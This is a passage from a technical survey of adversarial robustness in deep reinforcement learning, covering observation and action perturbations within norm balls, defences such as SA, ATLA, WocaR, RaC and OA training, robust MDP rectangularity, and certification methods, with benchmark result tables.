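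Convex relaxation can certify that no perturbation in the ball changes an agent's action. At ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their SA-DQN agents in test games of Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent of actions in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner. Because none of the Pong agent's actions could change, its perfect score of 21 held against every attack in the ball. For most tasks, however, they considered it impossible to certify a return because the environment and its rewards are too complex.

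Penalising the network's sensitivity does not directly address a policy like the grid agent's, which fails even without a network. **Alternating training**, or ATLA, trains the agent and a learned adversary in turns, keeping one fixed while the other improves. Because past observations help against a fixed adversary, Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. On Hopper, the lowest return under any of their attacks was 976 for ATLA without memory and 1,224 with it. Adding SA regularisation raised this to 1,772. Memory without adversarial training helped much less, raising the lowest return from 636 for an ordinary agent to 784.

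Earlier attempts to train on attacked observations had gone badly. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper agent trained under a gradient attack at every step ended with a return of about 6, even when it was not under attack.

**WocaR**, a 2022 method with Liang as first author, avoids training an attacker. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the method uses convex relaxation to work out which actions a false observation could trigger in each state. It then learns a worst-case action value, which assumes that from the next step onwards the victim always takes the most damaging of those actions:

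Q_wc(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ × min over a′ of Q_wc(s′, a′)].

Here a′ ranges over the actions the adversary could make the agent take in the next state s′. Training then favours actions with high worst-case values as well as high ordinary values.

### Lower returns at the same ε

In 2020, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return on Hopper from 3,168 to 734 and an SA-PPO agent's from 3,523 to 1,403. SA-PPO helped more on Humanoid, where the ordinary agent's return fell from 5,271 to 884 and the SA-PPO agent's from 6,624 to 6,074. In Pong, an ordinary DQN agent's return fell from 21 to −21 at ε = 1/255.

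Several of these defences soon looked weaker under stronger attacks. The table shows returns that Sun and colleagues reported in 2021, all with ε set to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant. The ATLA agents have memory and SA regularisation, and PA-ATLA uses alternating training with PA-AD as the adversary.

| Agent | No attack | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
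| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Ant, ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The SA-PPO agent on Ant kept 79 per cent of its return under RS and lost all of it under PA-AD, although the two attacks differed only in how they searched the ball. PA-AD was not always the strongest attack. The PA-ATLA agent on Hopper, which had trained against PA-AD, withstood it much better than it withstood the learned adversary.

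### Evaluations in 2026

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues compared eight regularisation methods using a far larger search for attacks. For each method and environment, they trained 432 RS attackers, 600 learned adversaries and 1,296 PA-AD attackers, all with different settings. This took about 1,382 hours of processor time per method and environment, compared with two to three hours to train a victim. For six of the eight methods, the table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under the three types of attack.

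| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

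Radial is an older method that minimises an upper bound on the training loss over the ball. WocaR was very fragile on its own, but adding the SA penalty raised the lowest return of both WocaR and Radial in all three environments. To explain this, Andam and colleagues derive a limit on each method's loss under attack. Each limit is the method's own penalty plus a total variation term like the one in Theorem 5, so a method that reduces only its own penalty leaves the other term uncontrolled.

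The new RaC methods let the designer set a tolerance, the fraction of the return that an attack may remove. Training raises the weight of the penalty when the estimated loss exceeds this tolerance and lowers it otherwise. A RaC method had the highest worst return in every environment, but training does not guarantee that losses stay within the tolerance. On Hopper, the RaC-Radial agent trained with a tolerance of 20 per cent but lost 43 per cent of its return under the strongest attack. A stricter tolerance could also lower the return under attack. On HalfCheetah, reducing it from 20 to 10 per cent cut RaC-Radial's return under RS from 4,680 to 888.

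These results describe one selected agent per method and environment, so a method may look bad because of an unlucky choice. Several agents' returns also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of up to about 2,000. Hopper still stands out because the highest of the methods' worst returns there was 1,487, close to the PA-ATLA agent's 1,529 from five years earlier. The two results are not exactly comparable, since the training and the number of attackers differed.

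All these defences require extra computation only during training, so the finished agent acts as quickly as an ordinary one. A victim can also reason about the ball while it acts. In pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, the victim keeps a belief, which is a list of the true states consistent with everything it has observed and done. If the victim knows ε, each observation rules out all states further than ε from it. The victim then takes the action whose lowest Q-value over the remaining states is highest. It predicts where that action will lead from each of those states, and the next observation shortens the list again.

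The method also uses this worst-case rule when learning Q. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested whether the protection comes from the learning or from the acting. For each learned Q, they had the victim act either by the worst-case rule or by taking the best action for the observed state. One test used a five-by-five grid with a reward of 10 for reaching a prize, −10 for hitting a bomb and a penalty of 1 per step, in which the attacker could report a neighbouring cell. Over 500 training runs and 21 attackers, acting by the worst-case rule gave a better worst return than acting in the ordinary way in 89.6 per cent of runs when Q was also learned by that rule, and in 76.4 per cent when Q was learned from attacked episodes by the ordinary update. Agents that used this second Q and acted in the ordinary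 way did about as badly as agents that had never trained under attack.

The gains were frequent but modest. With the pessimistic Q, the average worst return was −744 under the worst-case rule and −976 without it. An agent that wanders for the full 1,000 steps gets −1,000. The rule also lowered returns when there was no attacker. An ordinary agent then averaged 7.35 and the pessimistic agent −687, because the pessimistic agent's belief usually still contained three or four cells and it avoided any move that might be dangerous from one of them. In about 70 per cent of these episodes it never reached the prize or the bomb. Reporting the truth is also an admissible strategy for the adversary, and it was the worst case for the agent in 268 of the 500 runs.

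This victim has memory, so an attacker that observes only the true state is no longer the strongest. When Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers that could also observe the victim's belief, the victim's average return fell from −159 to −435.

Results were better on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. Random noise within ε = 0.05 reduced an ordinary agent's return from 500 to 291, and a random search for harmful observations reduced it to 300. With the same network and no further training, the worst-case rule restored the full 500 in both cases. Each decision took about 1.1 milliseconds, 34 times as long as an ordinary one. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test Atari games or compare their agents with SA-DQN or WocaR.

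The rule depends on the ball more directly than the training methods do, because the victim must know ε or an upper limit on it. In the CartPole tests, the victim also had the exact equations of motion. If an observation is wrong by more than ε, the victim may rule out the true state and plan for states it is not in. A faulty sensor can cause such an error, as can attacks outside the ball, such as images altered by a diffusion model. Protection is limited even when the victim knows ε correctly. In a two-run test where the attacker altered only CartPole's pole sensors, the worst return fell from 500 at ε = 0.05 to 140 at ε = 0.10.

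## Action adversaries: altered commands within the ball

An action adversary changes the command, not the observation. If the hopper's policy commands a hip torque of 0.5 and the adversary subtracts 0.2, the simulator applies 0.3, and the hopper ends the step in a different position than it would have without the change. The policy then observes the hopper's true position and can respond to it.

An action adversary can make the agent execute commands that its policy would never issue, but none further than ε from the intended one, however sensitive the policy network is. A state adversary can only trigger actions that the policy would take for some observation in the ball, though these may still be badly wrong, because an oversensitive network can reverse a torque after a tiny false reading. Smoothing the network therefore helps against false observations but gives no direct protection against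 altered commands. To limit the harm from altered commands, the agent has to avoid situations in which an error of ε is dangerous.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated ball that two forces push through a maze. A policy trained in the ordinary way steered the ball close to the wall, where a small error in the forces could cause a collision. A policy trained to account for altered forces kept the ball at a safe distance.

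### Replaced actions and blended actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced the two best-known models of action attack. Both have a parameter α between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's share of control. The victim's action is written a and the adversary's ā.

- **PR-MDP** (probabilistic action robust MDP): the environment receives a with probability 1 − α and ā with probability α.
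- **NR-MDP** (noisy action robust MDP): the environment always receives the blend (1 − α)a + αā.

The victim sees the true state, so some memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state, unlike in the three-state ring. Tessler and colleagues show this by treating each model as a game between victim and adversary. The policy can be deterministic in the PR-MDP but may have to be stochastic in the NR-MDP.

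The reason is visible in the Bellman equation for the PR-MDP, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give for tasks with finitely many states and actions:

V(s) = (1 − α) × max over a of Q(s, a) + α × min over b of Q(s, b).

Only one player's action reaches the environment at any step, so the two terms are separate. The victim's best choice is therefore the action with the highest Q, whatever the adversary would do if it took over, and the victim gains nothing by randomising.

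The values of Q account for later takeovers, which can make the best policy more cautious than an ordinary one. In Cliff Walking, a test task used by Liu and colleagues, a player crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other. Each move earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff between the corners earns −100 and returns the player to the start. The shortest route passes through ten cells directly above the cliff. If an adversary takes over with probability 0.2 and always steps down, the player gets past those cells without falling only about 11 per cent of the time. A route one row higher takes two more moves, but a single forced step down from it does not reach the cliff.

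In the NR-MDP both actions take effect together, so each player's best choice depends on the other's, and a predictable victim can earn less than one that randomizes. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state task in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is a², where a is the executed action. With α = 0.1, if the victim always commands 1, the adversary's best response is −1, which makes the executed action 0.8 and the reward 0.64. If the victim instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, a response of −1 produces 0.8 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average reward of 0.82. The adversary's best response is then 0, which holds the reward to 0.81.

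The coin helps only because the adversary must act before it sees the toss. An adversary that sees the command can always push it towards zero, which brings the reward back to 0.64. The same applies to an additive ball. With ε = 0.1 and clipping at −1 and 1, the fixed command earns 0.81 and the coin earns 0.905 if the adversary cannot see the toss. Definition 3.1 does not specify what the adversary sees, so it leaves open whether a random policy can do better than a fixed one.

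### Neither model is an ε-ball

The next table compares the actions that can reach the environment when α and ε are both 0.1.

| Intended action | PR-MDP | NR-MDP | Additive ball, clipped to [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 with probability 0.9, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 with probability 0.9, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
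| 1 | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

The NR-MDP gives the adversary an interval of the same width for every action, but centres it on (1 − α) times the intended action, or 0.9 times when α = 0.1. For the hopper's three torques, the interval becomes an ℓ∞ cube of radius α around (1 − α)a. A victim that knows α can correct for the shift by commanding 0.5 when it wants 0.45. The NR-MDP is therefore equivalent to an additive ball of radius α for a victim whose motors are weaker by a fraction α. The difference matters most at full power, where a hopper that needs its full torque to push off can lose 20 per cent of it in the NR-MDP and 10 per cent in the clipped ball. An additive ball would need a radius of 2α to contain every action the NR-MDP allows.

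The PR-MDP limits how often the adversary takes over, but not how much it can change the action. Takeovers happen at random, about 100 times in a 1,000-step episode, and each can turn a torque of 1 into −1, a change 20 times as large as ε = 0.1 permits. An ε-admissible adversary interferes at every step, but only slightly. A policy that copes well with either constant small errors or occasional torque reversals may still fail under the other.

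Liang and colleagues described earlier action attacks in terms of the replacement probability α, but gave their own action adversary an ℓp budget. They could then define state and action attacks with the same inequality, though this excluded rare, large disturbances. They used α in a separate test, in which random actions sometimes replaced the victim's. Both 2019 models remain in use, and Wu and colleagues present them as criteria for action robustness in their 2025 survey.

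### Training against the additive ball

Nie and colleagues study the additive model, with an ℓ∞ budget, under the name action-adversarial MDP.

Units are easier to choose for actions than for observations. Nie and colleagues scale every action to run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.2 means a fifth of any motor's maximum output. They used 0.2 for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 0.15 for Ant and 0.3 for a simulated lunar lander. They tuned these values for each task rather than taking them from measured motor errors.

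Their method learns a worst-case action value without training an adversary network:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of [min over p of the average of Q_adv(s′, a′ + p)].

Here a is the action that reaches the environment, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's choice in s′, and p is any perturbation of size at most ε. The value assumes that the strongest attack continues at every later step. WocaR uses a similar equation for state attacks, but its minimum covers the actions that a false observation could trigger. The minimum in this equation covers every perturbation within ε, even if the policy would never choose the resulting action.

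For a fixed policy, repeating the calculation converges to the true worst-case value, by the same contraction argument as for the SA-MDP. With neural networks, a gradient search of 15 to 20 steps estimates the worst p. Training then raises a weighted average of the ordinary value and Q_adv, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. In the version built on TD3, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies, raising these two values sometimes requires opposing changes to the network, in which case the program removes the conflicting part of each change before combining them.

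Nie and colleagues tested agents against random perturbations and two planned attacks. One attack chooses the perturbation that minimizes the ordinary Q. The other chooses the perturbation that minimizes Q_adv, which they trained separately for each victim. "OA" marks agents trained with Nie and colleagues' method, and "PR/NR" marks the better result from the two methods of Tessler and colleagues.

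| Agent | No attack | Random | Lowest Q | Lowest Q_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| Hopper, OA-PPO | 3,413 | 3,379 | 2,967 | 2,575 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Walker2d, PR/NR | 2,616 | 2,571 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
| Walker2d, OA-TD3 | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,006 | 1,172 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Ant, PR/NR | 705 | 439 | 184 | 56 |
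| Ant, OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 5,793 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| HalfCheetah, PR/NR | 1,461 | 1,390 | 1,323 | 676 |
| HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 11,036 | 7,786 | 3,228 |

Random errors within the ball hardly affected the ordinary Walker2d agent, but planned errors of the same maximum size cut its return by 81 per cent. The OA agents did best in every column, but the three OA-TD3 agents in the table still lost between 54 and 75 per cent of their returns under the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 lost a slightly larger share than ordinary TD3, so its higher return under attack comes more from a better policy overall than from greater robustness. The true worst-case returns may be lower still, because the tests did not include a separately trained adversary network like those Liang and colleagues had used for action attacks.

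The weak results for PR/NR call for some caution because Nie and colleagues used settings that Tessler and colleagues recommended after tuning on Hopper, including α = 0.1. In the NR-MDP, this α permits a change of 0.2 only when the victim commands full torque, so these agents trained against a weaker adversary than the one they faced on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Their very low returns on Ant and HalfCheetah without an attack suggest that the settings did not suit those tasks.

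How robust an agent appears depends heavily on ε. Under the Q_adv attack on Walker2d, OA-TD3's return was 4,099 at ε = 0.1, 1,172 at 0.2 and 351 at 0.4, compared with 2,492, 740 and 95 for ordinary TD3. Training OA-TD3 on Walker2d took 5.4 hours, while ordinary TD3 took 1.9 hours for the same number of steps. However, OA-TD3 needed only 2.7 hours to match ordinary TD3's return without an attack.

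Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed ε may be unrealistic, because the strength of real disturbances can vary within an episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fixed-strength attacks in training may be too mild in some situations and so destructive in others that the agent can no longer solve the task or learn from it. Its method adjusts the size of an attack to how critical the current state is. Agents trained this way did better across a wide range of attack sizes than agents trained at a fixed radius.

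A further problem for robots that first learn from recorded data is that this training keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The method in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) therefore trains a policy on clean data, prepares perturbations against it, and then continues training in an environment that applies them.

### Pushes, heavier robots and weak motors

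Much of the interest in action attacks comes from the hope that they can stand in for physical disturbances. Tessler and colleagues compare a takeover in the PR-MDP to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and the constant interference of the NR-MDP to a change in mass, since a heavier robot behaves somewhat as if a force were opposing its motors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) likewise disturbs actions to simulate differences in how the environment responds.

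A cart on a frictionless track shows when altered commands can represent a change in mass. If the cart becomes 25 per cent heavier, a force of 1 accelerates it only as much as a force of 0.8 did before. An NR-MDP with α = 0.1 just covers this, because it can reduce a command of 1 to 0.8. An additive ball with ε = 0.1 covers a cart up to 11 per cent heavier. Neither fully covers a lighter cart. If the mass falls by 10 per cent, a force of 1 accelerates the cart as much as a force of 1.11 would have before, and 1.11 is outside the permitted range of commands.

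The comparison is weaker for the hopper, which has three motors but can move in six independent ways. While it is in the air, its motors can swing its limbs but cannot change the speed of its centre of mass as an outside push can, so no change to the torques reproduces such a push. Extra weight in the torso also loads the leg even when the motors are off. The ball also contains many disturbances that a change in mass could not cause, because an adversary may weaken one command and strengthen the next, while a heavier robot stays heavier for the whole episode.

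Tessler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots, using neural networks for both the agent and the adversary. They tuned their settings on Hopper by training agents with α between 0.01 and 0.2, then running them without an adversary at body masses not seen in training. They then tried the chosen settings on other robots. To test abrupt disturbances, they replaced the agent's action with a random one with a given probability, which represents sudden interference with the motors rather than an outside force on the body.

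In most environments, agents trained under either model did better than an ordinary DDPG agent. They often earned more even without a disturbance, which Tessler and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect, since training against an adversary seems to produce better policies in general. Some of the improvement at changed masses may therefore have little to do with any similarity between changing the mass and attacking the actions. The results on Hopper also did not match the proposed pairing of models with disturbances. When the mass changed, PR-MDP training gave more consistent results, with the best values of α between 0.1 and 0.15, while NR-MDP training was very sensitive to small changes in settings.

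On InvertedPendulum, PR-MDP training produced a worse agent than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper did not transfer, or that the adversary had too much control for the agent to learn to balance the pole. They consider the method easier to use because a designer supplies only α instead of a list of possible physical changes, but acknowledge that, for the same reason, it cannot cover every kind of worst-case disturbance.

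Researchers can test physical changes directly instead of relying on the analogy. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) reports separate results for changed body mass, action noise and observation noise. Its method did better overall than the alternatives on both changed mass and action noise. This shows that one policy can handle both, but not that a policy that handles one will handle the other.

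Action attacks model faults in carrying out commands more directly. Liu and colleagues mention noisy or failed motors, and patients who refuse a prescribed drug, forget it or take too much. *Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the NR-MDP to public policy, where α represents people who defy a directive, such as those who break a lockdown. Blending makes sense here because, if 10 per cent of a population does the opposite of what the policymaker asks, average behaviour is a weighted average of the two actions.

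### When actions are discrete

The joystick moves in Atari games and the moves in Cliff Walking (up, right, down and left) have no natural distance between them. If a program numbers the four Cliff Walking moves from 0 to 3, "up" is closer to "right" than to "down", but only because of the numbering. Programs also represent a discrete action as a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Any two such lists are exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A ball with ε below 1 therefore contains only the chosen action, so the adversary can do nothing, while a larger ball contains every action and gives the adversary complete control. A norm ball makes sense when discrete actions have an order, as with ten throttle settings, where an attacker might be able to move the lever by one notch.

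For unordered actions, a distance between probability distributions can replace a distance between actions. Liu and colleagues show that every distribution an adversary can produce in the PR-MDP lies within a total variation distance of α from the victim's own. The PR-MDP is sometimes stricter than a total variation ball of radius α. If the victim chooses between left and right by coin toss and α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of "left" only to 0.55, whereas the ball would allow 0.60. If the victim always chooses "left", the adversary can lower that probability to 1 − α under either limit.

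This version of the problem also allows guarantees that are not possible for most robots. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, ARRLC, keeps a high and a low estimate of each value while it learns. After every episode it outputs a policy and a certificate consisting of two numbers. With high probability, the policy's worst-case return is at least the lower number, and no policy's worst-case return exceeds the higher one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of episodes ARRLC needs for high accuracy grows at the same rate as the minimum needed to learn an ordinary task of the same size.

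In tests on Cliff Walking and InvertedPendulum, ARRLC agents trained with α = 0.2 generally earned much more reward under disturbed actions than agents trained with a similar algorithm without the adversary. The disturbances were random actions or a fixed bad action, such as a step down towards the cliff. The certificate covers only an adversary that takes over at random moments. An attacker that can wait until the agent reaches the cliff edge needs far fewer interventions to do the same damage, and a per-step limit on the probability of takeover does not describe such an attacker.

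## Why a fixed per-step limit became the standard assumption

Researchers took the fixed per-step limit from work on image classifiers, where it stood for a change too small to notice. The usual values of ε do not come from measurements of attackers or sensors. Researchers also had practical reasons to keep the limit. It lets them analyse each time step separately, the norm ball it defines is easy to search, and a shared ε makes methods easy to compare. A guarantee over the whole ball also covers every attacker that stays inside it.

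### From image classifiers to game-playing agents

To attack an image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture, an attacker often searches for an altered picture x′ that changes the network's output as much as possible while ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Schott and colleagues present this as one of two usual formulations, and its constraint is the inequality in Definition 3.1. Huang and colleagues explain that, for pictures, the limit should make the change "less noticeable to a human observer".

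Huang and colleagues were the first to use such attacks on trained agents during play. They chose four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each combination they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept at most three of those that scored within 80 per cent of the best, and averaged the return under attack over ten episodes.

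The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if it were a weighted sum of its inputs. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the sum rises most when the attack adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the sum by 0.35. For a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy's preferred action was the right one and used the gradient to push the policy away from it. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest value, so its policy has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. For these agents, they first converted the values into probabilities.

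Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a policy's output because there are so many pixels. If a policy computed a weighted sum of its 28,224 inputs and every weight were 0.01 in size, changing each input by 0.001 could shift the sum by 0.28. With only the hopper's eleven readings, the same change would shift it by 0.00011.

Agents were vulnerable in every game and under every algorithm. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, particularly to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The attacker did not need the victim's network, because in most games perturbations computed for an agent trained with a different algorithm still lowered returns substantially, especially at larger ε. For ℓ1 attacks, these perturbations usually worked almost as well as ones computed for the victim.

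The experiments showed that agents share the weakness of classifiers, but they did not show that ε means the same thing for both. A classifier's attacker alters a single picture, whereas an agent's attacker can alter the input by up to ε at every step and lead the agent through a sequence of mistakes. "Unnoticeable" also has no obvious meaning for a hopper's eleven readings, because people don't look at them as they look at a picture. Huang and colleagues also suggested that an attacker might paint marks on a road to confuse a driverless car. Such marks stay in place while the viewing angle changes gradually, so their effects at successive steps are not independent.

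### Independent choices and rectangular sets

An ε-admissible attacker may use any perturbation in the ball at one step, whatever it does at the others. The theory of robust MDPs explains why this freedom is so convenient. A robust MDP is an MDP with uncertain transition probabilities, in which an imagined adversary picks the worst ones from a given set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls the set s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product with one factor for each state:

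P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ.

In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in other states. If two adversaries are permitted, so is any third that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest. State and action attacks on a fixed policy fit this description because a false observation or an altered command changes the probabilities of the next state, and the ball of permitted perturbations in one state does not depend on what the attacker does in another.

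A two-step task shows how much this simplifies the search for the worst case. The layout follows an example in Grand-Clément's notes, with invented payoffs. From the start, the victim reaches an exit worth 6 with probability p, and otherwise moves on to a second state. From there it reaches an exit worth 0 with probability q and an exit worth 10 with probability 1 − q. The expected return, without discounting, is

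6p + (1 − p) × 10(1 − q).

If the adversary can set p and q separately, each anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst-case return can be calculated backwards by solving two one-step problems. In the second state, the worst choice is q = 1, which makes that state worth 0. At the start, the alternatives are an exit worth 6 and the second state, worth 0, so the adversary chooses p = 0 and the worst-case return is 0.

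Now suppose that p and q must be equal, as they might be if a single lasting fault determined both. The adversary can no longer combine p = 0 with q = 1. Setting both to 0 gives a return of 10, and setting both to 1 gives 6. The minimum is 5.1, at p = q = 0.7, which solving the one-step problems separately would not have revealed.

A task with 1,000 steps and ten candidate perturbations at each step has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible perturbation sequences. Solving the Bellman equation for the SA-MDP takes only ten comparisons per state in each sweep, because the perturbation for each state can be chosen separately.

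Grand-Clément proves that, without rectangularity, it can be NP-hard to decide whether a fixed policy's worst-case return is at or below a given number. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time as problems grow. The proof uses a puzzle that asks whether a traveller can visit every city on a map exactly once and return home. The cities become states, the roads become the permitted transitions, and the victim earns 1 whenever it is at home, so the adversary tries to keep it away.

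The adversary's choices are linked because the probabilities of entering each city must sum to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. The average time between visits home therefore cannot exceed the number of cities, and the adversary can make every absence that long only if a complete tour exists. With five cities and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 2.44, if there is a tour and higher if there is none. A method that could always compute the worst-case return could therefore also determine whether a tour exists.

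Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, contrast this with rectangular sets, for which standard methods find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if the set has a suitable shape. They also explain that value iteration, when applied to a non-rectangular set, solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the two-step task it would return 0 instead of 5.1, and a policy trained on that figure would be too cautious. This matters in practice because the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular.

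Grand-Clément also shows that independence is close to the weakest assumption under which the robust Bellman equation works. The equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the uncertainty set is rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added to it.

Some attackers with linked choices can still be analysed one step at a time. If a few numbers summarise the link, such as the size of the last perturbation, a program can add them to the attacker's state and solve one-step problems again. Large problems remain hard even when the choices are independent, because the program still has to list the states and solve the one-step problem in each. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, which introduced the Radial method, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the exact worst-case return practically impossible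 to compute, even with a separate limit at each step. For a neural network, finding the worst perturbation of a single observation is already NP-hard, and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with episode length.

### Searching and bounding a ball

The shape of the ball allows an approximate search that takes little computation. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and a program can bring any oversized perturbation back into the ball by clipping or shrinking it. Bringing a perturbation back into a set such as "every image that this camera could produce" might itself be a hard problem.

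With a ball, researchers can also calculate limits on a network's output. Interval bound propagation, which Oikarinen and colleagues use in training, does this layer by layer. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ outputs 0.4 when the readings are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can change this by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the output lies between −0.1 and 0.9. If the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, as is common, the interval becomes 0 to 0.9. The program then repeats the calculation for the next layer, using this interval as input.

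The final interval contains every output that the attacker can cause, but it may be much too wide. Suppose the next layer subtracts one unit from another, and both compute 2x₁ − 3x₂. The true difference is always zero, but the interval method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.9 to 0.9.

Such bounds can certify single actions. If the lowest possible value of the preferred action is above the highest possible value of every other action, no perturbation in the ball can change the choice. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe an earlier method, CARRL, that uses the bounds while the agent acts, picking the action with the highest guaranteed value. If "left" is worth between 3 and 9 and "right" between 5 and 6, CARRL picks "right" because its guaranteed value is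 5 rather than 3.

The DQN version of Radial uses the bounds in training to penalise overlap between the intervals of different actions. It weights each overlap by how much worse the other action is, since confusing two equally good actions does no harm.

A certificate for the return is harder to obtain. Oikarinen and colleagues first use the bounds to list the actions that an attacker might trigger in each state. If the game and the policy are both deterministic, searching every sequence of these actions gives a lower bound on the return, but the number of sequences soon grows too large to search. Their faster substitute, greedy worst-case reward (GWC), always takes the listed action that the agent rates lowest. In a small test on only the first 80 frames of Freeway, GWC matched the exhaustive search at three attack sizes. At two others it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in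 the remaining three.

The next table compares GWC with an ordinary gradient attack on every frame.

| Agent | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 5/255 | GWC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.85 | −21 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.75 | 21 |
| Pong, Radial-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
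| RoadRunner, Radial-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

The ordinary A3C agent won every point of Pong under the gradient attack at 1/255, but its GWC score was the lowest possible. Either the attack missed harmful perturbations or the bounds were too loose. These scores are not enough to determine which, so the agent's true worst-case score at 1/255 could be anywhere from −21 to 21.

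Several methods certify returns without interval bounds by adding random noise to each observation before the policy sees it. A small adversarial shift then changes the distribution of noisy observations only slightly, so a program can compute a lower bound on the expected return. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, point out that such a certificate applies to the policy with added noise, not to the original one.

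The certificate that Li, Panda and Xiang derive in this way does not use a per-step limit at all. It limits the perturbation over the whole episode, and in the ℓ2 norm the condition is

√(‖p₁‖² + ‖p₂‖² + … + ‖p_T‖²) ≤ B.

An attacker that adds a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε at each of 1,000 steps reaches a total ℓ2 size of about 31.6ε over the episode, so a certificate with B = 1 covers it only up to about ε = 0.032. The per-step ball is convenient for certifying single actions, but much less so for certifying the return of a long episode.

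### Rankings at a shared ε

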